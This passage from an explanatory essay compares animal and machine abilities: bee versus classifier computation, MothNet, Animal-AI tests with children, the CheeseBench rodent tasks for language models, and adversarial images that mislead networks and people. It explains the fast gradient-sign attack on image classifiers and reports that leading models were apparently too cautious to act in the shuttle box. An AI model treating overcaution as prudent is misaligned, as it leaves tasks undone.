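But this network is much more accurate than the bees, and the aim was to compare the two at equal performance. Lee and colleagues also list results for older, smaller systems, including a prototypical network, which assigns a new picture to the category whose examples it most resembles on average. With only four layers of 64 channels, it was right 55.5% of the time on CIFAR-FS, almost exactly the estimate for bees. By the same method of counting, it needs about 14 million multiply-adds, or 3 × 10⁷ FLOP, so the bee uses about 770 times as much computation. guicost's figure is therefore roughly right, but for a different network. The larger network is 17 points more accurate than the prototypical network but needs nearly 40 times as much computation.

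The table gives the bee's computation divided by the network's, using the full range of estimates for the bee.

| Estimate for the bee, per choice | guicost's figure for the network | ResNet-12, recounted (72.8% correct) | Four-layer network (55.5% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 3 × 10⁸ FLOP | 17 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Central: 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 1,000 | 20 | 770 |
| High: 2 × 10¹² FLOP | 90,000 | 1,800 | 65,000 |

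At the low end, the better network uses three times as much computation as the bee. Other reasonable assumptions would also change the results. The bee has five pictures to look at on each visit, the sample and the four options, while the network's figure covers only one. If the network had to process all five, every ratio of bee to network computation would fall to a fifth of its value. If the bee needed 30 seconds to choose instead of five, every ratio would be six times as high.

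The networks could probably also use less computation. One commenter on the post said that engineers can cut it at least tenfold with little loss of accuracy, for instance by storing parameters in eight bits or dropping connections whose strength is near zero. *12 mJ per Class On-Device Online Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) supports the general point, since a lighter type of network needed 5.7 times less computation than ResNet-12 and was only slightly less accurate on a related test with slightly larger training sets.

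### Is the comparison fair to the bee?

guicost thought that the largest bias against bees was probably the one Rohin Shah objected to, that the network has only one task. Shah gave three ways in which this could matter:

- Bees use their eyesight to detect movement and depth, whereas the network needs only features that help with classification.
- Even at classification, bees probably cope with a wider range of images.
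- A bee may know the right answer and go somewhere else because it wants something else.

Shah's factor of 50 would reduce the ratio from 1,000 to 20 and, by his estimate, move the median date for transformative AI from 2035 to about 2045. The recount of ResNet-12 also gives 20, but this is a coincidence, because the recount corrects the arithmetic while Shah's factor adjusts for the bee's other abilities. Applying both would give 0.4, which would make the bee the more efficient of the two. With the four-layer network, Shah's adjustment gives about 15.

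guicost did try a rough check on the problem of the bee's other tasks. Carlsmith had guessed that between 0.3% and 10% of the human visual cortex does the kind of work that image classifiers do. If the same share of a bee's mushroom bodies were at work in the maze, one choice would take between about 6 × 10⁷ and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP. guicost concluded that bees would still be less efficient than the network. Against the recounted ResNet-12, though, the ratio is between 0.06 and 2, so the bee is more likely to be ahead. It remains behind only the four-layer network. A guess about human brains is weak evidence about bees, but at least it shows how easily the result can be reversed.

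The bees may also have seen the pictures at too low a resolution for this task. guicost estimated that they chose from so far away that each picture covered only about 20 × 20 pixels, less than half as many as the network received. They were right about 60% of the time even when the correct picture was identical to the sample, and matching by category was no harder for them. This suggests that something other than recognising the category limited their score. Poor resolution and Shah's wandering bees are both plausible explanations. Zhang and colleagues published separate results for two bees, which ranged from 57% to 85% in different tests. In the test with completely new pictures, one of them chose correctly 29 times out of 34, so the 60% average may reflect the maze as much as what a bee can recognise.

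A commenter worried that the task might be close to impossible for anyone at such low resolution. guicost replied that the best models at the time were about 90% accurate on CIFAR-FS. But CIFAR-FS has different pictures, with more pixels. Giving the network the 16 pictures from the maze, blurred to match a bee's eyesight, would have been better, but guicost didn't do this.

The commenters also disagreed about whether bees are narrow. Shah expected a network trained on photographs to fail on very different images, such as stylised ones, and expected bees to manage. Another commenter recalled that bees were surprisingly narrow and bad at abstract shapes. guicost sided with Shah, citing a 1996 experiment in which bees learned to sort abstract figures by symmetry with about 85% accuracy. The result with grey pictures in the maze is some further evidence for Shah's view, though removing colour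 is a smaller change than turning a photograph into a drawing.

### How many examples each one needs

guicost judged bees to be far more sample-efficient, meaning that they reach a given performance with fewer examples. A bee trained with four pictures and about 80 rewarded visits, after two days of getting used to the maze. The network trained on 48,000 photographs. By Lee and colleagues' description, it went through about 21,000 practice tests with 55 pictures in each, so the program presented a picture more than a million times.

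If the network's training corresponds to evolution and development, the comparison starts after training and favours the network. The trained network needs to process each new example only once, while bees in an experiment on human faces took about 30 choices to become reasonably accurate. guicost suspected, without much confidence, that bees need the repetition to work out what the experimenter wants rather than to learn the pictures. The network doesn't have this problem because its engineers built the task into it.

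The network's test was harder in one respect, because all its test categories were new, while the bees' new pictures still belonged to the four kinds they had trained on. On most of its test sets, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the categories it had trained on, but its accuracy on new categories depended on how different they were. It scored 72.0% on new categories in CIFAR-FS but only 41.1% in FC100, where the test categories come from different broad groups than the training categories and guessing gives 20%. What the network had learned about how to learn was therefore fairly narrow too.

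The comparison also leaves out the computation used in training, but this network did not obviously use more of it than a bee, although it was trained on vastly more pictures. A common rule of thumb, which *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (2025) also uses, is that calculating how to adjust the parameters takes twice as much computation as processing the picture. The whole training then comes to about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. At the central estimate, a bee's brain does that much in just over three days, about as long as the bees had been training when their tests began. Even if the network's training had taken several times as much computation, a bee's brain could do that much within a worker's six-week life.

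### A network modelled on a moth

A bee may learn from few examples because evolution has given it useful knowledge about flowers and landscapes, or because its brain has a good way of learning. Delahunt and Kutz (2018), in *Putting a bug in ML*, tested the second possibility with MothNet, a computer model of the circuit that a hawkmoth uses to learn smells. They gave it handwritten digits, which a moth's brain is very unlikely to have evolved to recognize.

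In the moth, signals from the antennae reach about 60 units, each responding to one feature of a smell. The units connect at random to about 4,000 Kenyon cells in the mushroom bodies, which send signals to a few dozen output neurons. Delahunt and Kutz replaced smells with the brightness of 85 pixels, one per unit. Their model had 2,550 Kenyon cells and ten output neurons, one for each digit.

When a moth tastes sugar, its brain releases a chemical called octopamine, which raises activity and allows connections to change. In MothNet, a connection then grows according to how active the neurons at both ends are:

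change in strength = growth rate × activity of first neuron × activity of second neuron

Connections from the Kenyon cells to the output neurons weaken when they aren't in use. The program never calculates how wrong the final answer was, a step used in training ordinary networks. The rule works because only a small share of Kenyon cells respond to any one digit. If too many respond, learning one digit strengthens the response to every digit, and if too few do, the signal becomes unreliable. The model did best when 5% to 20% of the cells were active, close to the 5% to 15% biologists commonly see in living brains.

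After one to ten examples of each digit, MothNet usually classified 70% to 80% of new digits correctly. With fewer than ten examples, it did better than several standard methods, including ordinary neural networks. Its accuracy levelled off at about 75%, and the standard methods overtook it somewhere between 30 and 100 examples per digit. With thousands of examples and whole images, those methods can exceed 99%.

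The results for very small numbers of examples are less impressive than they look, because they relied on another 150 labelled digits. Delahunt and Kutz used these to calculate how each output neuron typically responds to each digit, and then used those statistics to interpret the outputs. They acknowledge that this would not be practical when examples really are scarce. When MothNet simply chose the digit with the strongest output, its accuracy after one example of each digit fell from 72% to 47%. With more examples, MothNet using this simpler method was about as good as an ordinary neural network.

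Still, 47% is well above chance, and the model had no earlier practice with similar pictures. The specialised one-shot methods in the comparison first trained on 24,000 other handwritten characters. Delahunt and Kutz estimated that one of them would get about 44% of the digits right under the same conditions. An insect's wiring and learning rule may therefore explain some of its sample efficiency, even without inherited knowledge of the subject.

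Bees may also need to see the same picture many times because repetition partly makes up for synapses that change slowly. When MothNet had a biologically realistic growth rate and one example of each digit, presenting that example five times was enough to raise accuracy from about 35% to over 60%. When the researchers set the growth rate unnaturally high, the model reached about 75% from one example, and repeating the example did not help.

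### Few-shot learning since the comparison

If the best models were already right about 90% of the time on CIFAR-FS in 2021, tests of this kind were no longer a good way to show that bees are ahead. Systems trained only on the small dataset provided improved more slowly. *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) lists one-shot results between 72% and 77% for a series of these systems, starting with the one from Lee and colleagues.

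Few-shot learning with a small network and little earlier training remains hard. In *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026), a light network scored about 53% on a one-shot test with larger photographs. That is 6.4 points below the score Lee and colleagues reported in 2019 for a ResNet-12 with a similar classifier, though the two groups trained their networks differently.

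The other approach is to start with a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* tested this on nine kinds of image. One such network was right 91.6% of the time on flowers, 47.7% on fungi and 62.0% on quick sketches, which are the closest of the nine to Shah's stylised images. Some of these differences must come from how alike the categories are, since one mushroom can look very much like another. The network still did better on the sketches than Shah had guessed, but nobody has tested bees on them.

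## Animal cognition tests given to machines

The comparison of bees with an image classifier combined two experiments that different people had run for different purposes, and it covered only one kind of task. Since 2019, researchers have instead rebuilt animal cognition tests so that machines can take them. Most of these tests come from work on rodents, birds and apes, so they provide little direct evidence about insects. But they cover many abilities, and sceptics who rank machines below animals usually have a range of abilities in mind.

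### Why use tests made for animals?

Psychologists can't give a rat instructions or ask it questions, so they place food that the animal should be able to reach only if it has the ability they are testing, and watch what it does. The same method works for programs without language, and it gives programs with language less chance to succeed by repeating what people have written.

Animal tests also include safeguards against simpler explanations. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes three rules. The experimenter assumes only basic abilities, such as moving around and wanting food. The animal must need the ability under study to succeed. Nothing else, such as a scent trail in a maze, may lead the animal to the food, a precaution that Clever Hans's early audiences did not take.

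Finally, the result that matters is often the animal's first attempt, because practice might teach it a series of moves that happens to work. Machine learning researchers usually did the opposite, training a program on thousands of mazes and then testing it on more mazes of the same type. To show how much this matters, Beyret and colleagues trained one program on simple two-by-two mazes and another on arenas with walls in random places. They then tested both on four types of maze:

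| Test maze | Trained on two-by-two mazes | Trained on random walls |
|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two | 99% | 64% |
| Three-by-three | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled | 55% | 53% |
| Circular | 41% | 39% |

The program trained on mazes looked nearly perfect until the mazes changed. Beyret and colleagues emphasise that the success rate of the other program, which had more varied training, fell less. But that program still did worse on every maze, by 35 percentage points on the two-by-two mazes and by two on the scrambled and circular ones, so the varied training had not made it a better navigator.

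Animal cognition tests rely on motivation and knowledge that a new network lacks. A rat already wants food and knows that it can't walk through walls, whereas the network has to learn both. It may therefore fail a memory test for reasons unrelated to memory.

### The Animal-AI arena

The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated square arena, 40 units on each side, with simple but realistic physics. A program, called an agent, controls a ball one unit across. The ball can move forwards or backwards and turn, but it can't jump or hold things. The agent receives the picture from a single camera and a reading of the ball's speed.

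Food takes the form of coloured balls. A green one ends the trial, while a yellow one adds points and usually lets the trial continue. Red balls and red patches of floor cost points and end the trial, and orange patches cost points for as long as the agent stays on them. Researchers build the apparatus from walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes. The agent also loses points as time passes:

score = value of food − penalties − (steps taken / steps allowed)

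An agent that finds food worth 2 points halfway through the allowed time scores 1.5, and one that finds nothing scores −1. To pass a test, an agent usually has to collect all the food it could reach in time.

Crosby, Beyret and colleagues (2020), in *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition*, describe 300 tasks, each in three slightly different versions. One of the simplest to understand is the detour, which psychologists have used with dingoes, among other animals:

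1. The agent starts in front of a barrier with food behind it. In some versions the barrier is transparent, so the food is in plain view.
2. If the agent moves straight towards the food, it runs into the barrier and loses points while it pushes.
3. To succeed, it has to turn away from the food and travel along the barrier.
4. When it has passed the end, it has to turn back and reach the food before time runs out.

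Other tests involve food that disappears from view. Chicks only a few days old can keep track of a hidden object. In one setup, a chick watches an object it has become attached to go out of sight, then can search behind two screens, one of which is too small to hide the object. A chick that keeps track of the object should search behind the larger screen. In one of the arena's versions, the agent sees food on a red patch. The lights then go out, so the camera returns a black picture, and the food rolls behind a wall.

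### The 2019 competition

About 60 teams entered the Animal-AI Olympics, a four-month competition in 2019. They could build any practice arenas they liked from the objects used in the tests, but the organisers kept the tests themselves secret. *Challenge Accepted* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2019) explains that the secrecy was meant to keep the comparison with animals close, since animals don't know the exact tasks in advance either. The teams did get some indirect information about the tests, because they learned how many each submitted agent had passed.

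Most teams used reinforcement learning. The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, built practice arenas by hand and adjusted his agent's training after watching what it did wrong. For example, he gave it a small reward for moving upwards, which taught it to look for ramps.

The table gives the percentage of tests that agents passed. The simple program had no training and just steered towards the side of the picture with more food-coloured pixels. The last two columns cover only agents that beat the simple program overall, and the best scores in different rows may belong to different agents.

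| Category | Simple program | Average agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory tasks | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Choice between two arms of a Y-shaped maze | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Mazes with several arms | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Working out where food must be by elimination | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Waiting for a better reward | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
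| Hidden objects | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Choosing the larger quantity | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Familiar tasks with changed colours or surprises | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Finding the way when the lights go out | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

The agents were clearly better than the simple program at detours and mazes, where heading straight for food doesn't work, but they were far from reliable. The average agent was no better at choosing the larger quantity than a program that compares patches of colour. That program's score of 41% suggests that an agent could pass many of these tests without any sense of number, much as MaBouDi's bees used visual features to choose the right pictures.

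Results also varied a lot within categories. In the detours category, the best agent passed seven of the nine tests with food inside a cylinder, and the ten best teams averaged 48% on them, according to the competition's website, Animal-AI Olympics. In recreations of Edward Thorndike's experiments, in which cats, dogs and chicks had to escape from a confined space, the best score was nine out of 18.

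The agents did worst on tool use. This category includes versions of Köhler's test with boxes and a banana, which the Finnish researchers also used as the model for their bumblebee test. Most of the fully prepared bees passed, but they had already handled the ball, whereas the agents had never seen their test.

### The same tests for children

Scores like these are hard to judge without knowing how living subjects would do on the same tests. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues therefore turned 40 of them into an online game for children aged 6 to 10, as they report in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022). They started with 59 children and 54 agents from the competition, then excluded seven children and 24 agents that did too badly on the four simplest tests, which involved little more than fetching food in the open. They compared the remaining 52 children and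 30 agents.

The remaining children averaged 61% of the available points, and the agents averaged 34%. The two groups were about equal at fetching food and at simple choices, but the children did significantly better on each of the eight harder levels. At least six children passed every test. The two best agents, Makoviichuk's *Trrrrr* and the runner-up *ironbar*, outscored only about a fifth of the children.

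The agents also did significantly worse at fetching food when the walls, floor and ceiling had unusual colours, though this didn't alter the task. *Trrrrr* could get round a Y-shaped fence to food inside it but failed when it started inside the fence with the food beyond the point. Voudouris and colleagues call this change irrelevant too, but an agent inside the fence has to find its way out, which may be a harder problem, so the change of colour is better evidence of brittleness.

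The children had twice as long as the agents for each test, to allow for slower reactions, and they could learn from one test to the next. Their scores depended more on their experience of video games than on their age, so some of the variation came from skill with the controls. The agents' one advantage was a direct reading of their speed, which may be why the best two outperformed the average child at finding their way in the dark.

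*Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) calls the competition's results disappointing and presents a version of the arena in which the agent has four legs and eight joints. Moving the agent in the original arena takes almost no skill, but controlling a body is much of what an insect's or a mouse's brain has to do.

### Later agents and language models

Agents trained by newer methods didn't always do better. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) tested Dreamer-v3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a model of its surroundings and had done well in the video game *Minecraft*. The tests were public by then, so the researchers trained it on one version of each of the 300 tasks, for a total of 25 million steps, before testing it on all three versions. It would have come only 25th in the 2019 competition, two places ahead of a program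 that followed simple handwritten rules. *Ironbar*, which came second in that competition, had trained for 20 million steps without seeing any of the tests.

Dreamer-v3 did better on a test based on the Skinner box, a chamber in which a rat presses a lever for food. Over two million training steps, its agent learned to press a button and then collect the food that appeared. It learned better when the researchers started it right in front of the button and moved its starting point further away in stages, as animal trainers do when they teach difficult actions. An older method called PPO didn't do significantly better than random moves, even when trained this way.

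*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), by Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues, was the first paper to test language models in the arena. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could complete some of the tasks but seemed to lack people's common sense about physical objects. These are 2024 models, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

### Nine rodent tests in text

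Later language models did much better on a different set of animal tests. In April 2026, Zacharie Bugaud of the Astera Institute released CheeseBench, which turns nine standard laboratory tests for rodents into text. Bugaud (2026), in *CheeseBench*, lists the success rates he estimated for the animals from published research:

| Test | What the animal has to do | Animal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
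| Morris water maze | Find a platform hidden under water | Mouse | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the one real escape hole | Mouse | 80% |
| Star maze | Reach the goal in a five-armed maze | Mouse | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the arm with the reward | Mouse | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Collect food from four of eight arms without going back into any | Mouse | 70% |
| Delayed non-match | Choose whichever option differs from one seen earlier | Rat | 80% |
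| Operant chamber (Skinner box) | Press the correct lever for a reward | Mouse | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Cross to the other side when a signal warns of a shock | Rat | 70% |
| Place preference | Prefer the chamber where rewards came | Mouse | 75% |

The model receives a drawing of the apparatus in keyboard characters, with hash signs for walls and an arrow for its own position. The three kinds of drawing are a map from above, a smaller map centred on the model's position, and a rough view from ground level. The model can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay put. It sends up to eight actions at a time, sees its last five exchanges with the environment, and can keep notes of up to 500 characters. The instructions are identical for all nine tests. They are to collect as much reward as possible, with general advice such as to repeat what was rewarded, but they do not state the goal.

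Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average success rate of the 13 language models, 86.7%, compared with 78.9% for the rodents and 38.0% for random moves. The other models that scored above the rodents were GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, with 82.2% each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 81.1%. The best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with 68.0%.

The largest improvement was on the radial maze, where a model has to remember, over 20 or more steps, which arms it has already visited. No open-weight model succeeded more than 10% of the time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 90% of its trials and Opus 4.7 in all of them.

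In the shuttle box the order was reversed. A larger Qwen model avoided the shock 95% of the time, while most of the leading commercial models did so 10% to 40% of the time. Bugaud suggests that the commercial models are too cautious to act before they are sure what the reward depends on, and so run out of their 50 steps. If Opus 4.7 also scored 10% to 40%, it must have averaged about 92% to 96% on the other eight tests.

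### Is that as good as a rat?

The results do not establish that Opus 4.7 now outperforms rats. Seven of the nine rodent figures are for mice, and the comparison has more serious problems.

Mice and rats have not taken these tests in text form, so Bugaud used learning curves from published experiments to estimate how often a trained animal would have met a pass mark suited to the text version. The original researchers had often measured something else, such as how far a mouse swam before it found the platform. Bugaud calls the estimates "order-of-magnitude reference points". They also depend on which animals he chose. His 70% for the shuttle box comes from rats that exercised, while rats that didn't exercise reach about 53%.

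Some of the text versions also leave out the difficulty that made the original test useful. In the water maze, a mouse can't see the platform and has to find it using landmarks around the pool. The text version marks the platform with a symbol on the map. A simple route-finding program that reads the symbols succeeds every time, so a language model's success isn't evidence that it can learn a place from landmarks. The text version of the star maze also shows the goal. In the radial maze, the rodent figure counts only trials without a repeat visit, but the text version has no explicit penalty for going back, so Opus 4.7 may have been held to a lower standard.

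The scoring method also raises the models' results. Each model took every test with all three kinds of drawing, and only its best result for each test counted. With only ten trials per drawing, luck can raise that best result. If a model's true success rate were 75% on every test with every drawing, its expected score would be about 86%, nearly the same as Opus 4.7's. The real effect is probably smaller, since a model that always passes a test can't gain from luck. Bugaud reports that counting only the map from above lowers most scores by around 5 to 15 points. This would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, a range that runs from clearly below the rodents to just above them.

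The numbers of trials are small. Opus 4.7 passed 78 of 90 counted trials, and the rodent average is equivalent to passing 71. Ten successes in ten radial maze trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, about the same as the rodent figure.

The result also depends on how the model is connected to the test. Bugaud varied the connection for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its success rate ranged from 20%, when it could send 16 actions at a time, to 57%, when it saw only its last exchange. Some of this variation was chance, since the model scored 31.1%, 45.9% and 46.7% in different sets of runs with what appear to be the same default settings. Bugaud didn't vary the connection for Opus 4.7, so nobody knows whether its score is as sensitive. He concludes that the benchmark measures a model and its interface together.

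Language models may also have had more preparation than the rodents. Their instructions include a statement that they are taking part in a behavioural experiment. These experiments are among the best known in psychology, and a large language model's training data almost certainly includes descriptions of them, so they aren't new to the model in the way a maze is new to a mouse. However, Bugaud's figures for the animals come from the end of four to 30 training sessions, while the models had to work out what to do within a single run.

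The score doesn't show that Opus 4.7 is equal to a rat or a mouse. The comparison between language models is more reliable because they all took the same tests with the same instructions and space for notes. It shows that in simple text worlds, newer models can keep track of where they have been and discover an unstated goal from rewards, which earlier and smaller models mostly could not do.

Averages also hide how much a machine's results vary between tests. Bugaud tested a simple reinforcement learning program that stores the value of each action in a table. It succeeded in 100% of shuttle box trials and 98% of lever-pressing trials, but never in the maze tests. The rodents' estimated success rates are all between 70% and 90%. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect, the ranking depends on how much weight each test gets. If learning to avoid danger counted most, the program would rank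 above most of the leading language models.

### Failures that may not show a lack of ability

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that people who compare humans with machines should distinguish performance from competence. A comparison is fair only if both sides face similar incidental obstacles, such as poor eyesight or awkward controls. Voudouris and colleagues cite him to support testing children and agents in the same arena.

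In the competition's tests of support and gravity, the average agent did worse than the simple program, but the low scores are weak evidence of what the agents had learned about gravity. Crosby and colleagues watched the agents and found that many didn't recognise food in the upper half of the picture. They had probably trained mostly with food on the ground.

GPT-4.1's score of zero in the radial maze may be another case. It mostly chose to stay where it was, so the test hardly measured its memory. The shuttle box is harder to judge. If Bugaud is right about caution, the leading models might learn the link between the signal and the shock but act on it too late. But the test also measures whether they act in time, and a rat that understood the signal but didn't move would still get a shock.

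A machine can also pass a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, so researchers should look for incidental causes of success as well as failure. For example, an agent may choose the larger quantity by comparing patches of colour, and a language model may reach the hidden platform by reading the map.

### An idealised standard

The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes a related complaint, that people hold machines to a standard that real humans don't meet. In 2013, writing about comparisons between humans and animals, he called the exaggeration of human abilities "anthropofabulation". Voudouris and colleagues point out that bending a piece of wire into a hook looks easy, but children don't reliably think of it until they are 8 to 10 years old. Adults, they add, sometimes avoid a trap that lies above the food, even though they know the food can't fall upwards into it.

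Beyret and colleagues wrote in 2019 that human performance on the Animal-AI tests was close to 100%, but this was an assumption. The children averaged 61% of the points, below the average pass mark, and like the agents they did poorly on tool use. Adults might do better, but judging the agents against near-perfect scores would have exaggerated how far they were behind the children.

Using real children as the standard narrows the gap, but the 2019 agents were still well behind them on most of the tests. Buckner's complaint is a good reason to measure people, but it doesn't fully explain the agents' lower scores. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same kind of comparison on a larger scale in *COGGYM*, which compares language models with people's actual answers in 258 experiments.

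The rodents in CheeseBench fail about one trial in five, so the benchmark doesn't set perfection as the standard for animals or machines. In this respect it avoids Buckner's objection to idealised human baselines. But an estimated animal baseline can be as misleading, and may be too high or too low.

### Can any failure be excused?

A sceptic may reply that, if these arguments are accepted, no test could show that a machine lacks an ability. When an agent fails, its defenders can blame the camera, the controls or the time limit, or say that people would have failed too.

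This is a fair reply to anyone who offers an excuse without testing it. But most excuses can be tested. If agents failed the gravity tests because they didn't recognise food high in the picture, they should improve after training with food in high places. If the leading language models were too cautious in the shuttle box, they should do better with more than 50 steps or with instructions to act early. If the systems still failed, the excuse would be wrong and the case that they lack the ability would be stronger.

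Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 nearly always succeeded in the radial maze with only 500 characters for notes, which makes that limit a less convincing explanation for the open-weight models' failures. Unfamiliarity with the tests alone is also a less convincing explanation for the 2019 agents' failures, because Dreamer-v3 had practised on a version of every task and still did worse than the best of those agents. Dreamer-v3's training may have been too short or badly organised, which researchers could check by training it for longer or in a different order.

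## Images altered to mislead machines and brains

The tests borrowed from animals mostly measured whether a machine could do a task at all. Adversarial images make a network fail at a task it normally does well, such as naming the object in a photograph, through changes too small to notice. For years researchers cited these images as the standard proof that artificial networks are brittle in a way that brains are not, but before 2018 hardly anyone had tested them on a brain.

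### How to mislead a network

In the best-known case, a network correctly identifies a photograph of a panda, but labels it "gibbon" after somebody adds a faint pattern. The example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. The pattern is too faint to store in an ordinary image file, which has 256 levels for each colour.

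A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The attacker sets a limit, ε, on how far any of them may move:

|new value − old value| ≤ ε, for every number in the picture

The quickest attack moves every number by the full ε, in whichever direction increases the network's error:

new value = old value + ε × (+1 if raising this number increases the error, −1 if it lowers it)

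Training a model involves calculating how its error depends on each parameter. Extending this calculation back to the input image gives the direction to change every pixel in one pass, so that the altered image misleads the model.

Goodfellow and his colleagues thought that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like simple weighted sums. Suppose a program multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in an image by either +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and answers "panda" if the total is above zero. A photograph of a panda scores 0.5. The attacker moves every number by 0.004, about one level out of 255, in whichever direction lowers the total. Each change lowers it by only 0.000004, but together they lower it by 0.6, to −0.1, and the answer becomes "gibbon". Changes of the same size in random directions, like ordinary graininess, would mostly cancel out and typically move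 the total by about 0.0015, so a network can cope well with graininess and still fail under attack.

The attack takes a single calculation, so it is fast enough to use on every picture in a training set (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). In adversarial training, engineers keep altering the training pictures to mislead the current network, and train it to give the original labels anyway. This makes networks much harder to mislead.

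### The same trick on people

A picture altered to mislead one network often misleads others with a different design, so it might also mislead people, even though nobody can calculate which changes would mislead a human brain. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to mislead ten networks at once, after blurring the networks' input roughly as the eye does. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 65 milliseconds each, followed by flickering noise, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, which is visible but not enough to change what a person with plenty of time thinks the picture shows.

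An alteration might cause errors just by making the picture worse. As a control, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it. The flipped alteration disturbed the picture by the same amount but hardly affected the networks. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants. People's error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the alteration the right way up than upside down. In another of Elsayed's controls, neither of the answers offered was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the answer the alteration favoured more often than chance.

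People with no time limit were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's many feedback connections may correct the error if they have time to act, or that attacks designed on networks without feedback don't work on a brain that is using feedback.

Veerabadran and colleagues found a small effect even without a time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, for instance an omelette altered towards "cat" in one and towards "truck" in the other, and asked which looked more like a cat. Each of their three main experiments of this kind had about 390 participants. When no pixel value changed by more than two levels out of 255, people chose the version altered towards the category in the question 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to design the alterations did so 85.3% of the time.

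The human effect is only two points above chance, compared with 35 for the network. Someone who picks the slightly more catlike omelette hasn't mistaken it for a cat, so the effect isn't brittleness. Participants made few errors when naming single pictures, even with changes of 16 levels. The experiment shows that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, but that people give them far less weight.

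Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people could often anticipate the labels a machine would give to pictures, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that this agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and pictures. Some of it came from educated guesses based on colour and the short list of answers, and it dropped to near chance when they controlled for these cues. The omelette experiment is less open to this objection, because people chose differently between the same two pictures when the question changed.

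### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked neurons directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where neurons respond to particular kinds of object. Each day followed the same routine:

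1. An artificial network that stood in for the neurons calculated which alterations should change each site's firing the most.
2. The monkey saw the original and altered pictures for a tenth of a second each while electrodes recorded the response.
3. The researchers retrained the network on the recordings, so that the next day's alterations would be better.

Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest alterations grew 2.7-fold. The researchers then compared the sites with units in artificial networks:

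sensitivity = average of the largest change in response found for each picture / normal variation in response between pictures

In a standard network, the alterations shifted units' activity by more than ten times its normal variation. The monkey's neurons were about a tenth as sensitive, as the usual view of brains would predict. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in networks with adversarial training, and the true difference may be larger because the attack on the monkey relied on an imperfect model.

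The changes were tiny. The researchers measured the overall size of an alteration like this, with each number in the picture running from 0 to 1:

overall size = √(sum of the squared changes to all the numbers)

Changing one pixel from black to white counts as an alteration of size 1.73. At size 1, people trying to detect the alterations were right 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing. At about size 2.5, the neurons responded as strongly to a picture from the category that usually excited them least as to one from the category that usually excited them most. At size 10, they fired more than they did for any natural category, much as Tinbergen's gull chicks preferred the painted rod.

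Guo and colleagues' result counts against the assumption that brains are robust because each part of them is. But they didn't test what the monkey thought it saw, and a neuron can be sensitive to an altered image without the monkey seeing the wrong thing. They leave open whether recognition is less robust than it seems or whether the brain corrects the errors of individual neurons by combining many of them.

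### Larger changes that steer people

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether image alterations designed to fool adversarially trained networks also fool people. Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. When the alterations had an overall size of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong answer, participants gave it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Alterations of the same size designed on a standard network had almost no effect. Blending in part of a photograph of the target animal also had almost no effect.

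The studies altered images by very different amounts. The table shows these amounts on a single scale, where two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart.

| | Who saw the pictures | Viewing time | Overall size of change | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 people | 63 or 71 ms | about 49 | More errors than with the upside-down control |
| Guo and colleagues | A monkey | 100 ms | 1 to 10 | Neurons changed which pictures they responded to |
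| Veerabadran and colleagues | About 390 people per experiment | No limit | about 3 to 24 | At the smallest size, 52% chose the favoured picture |
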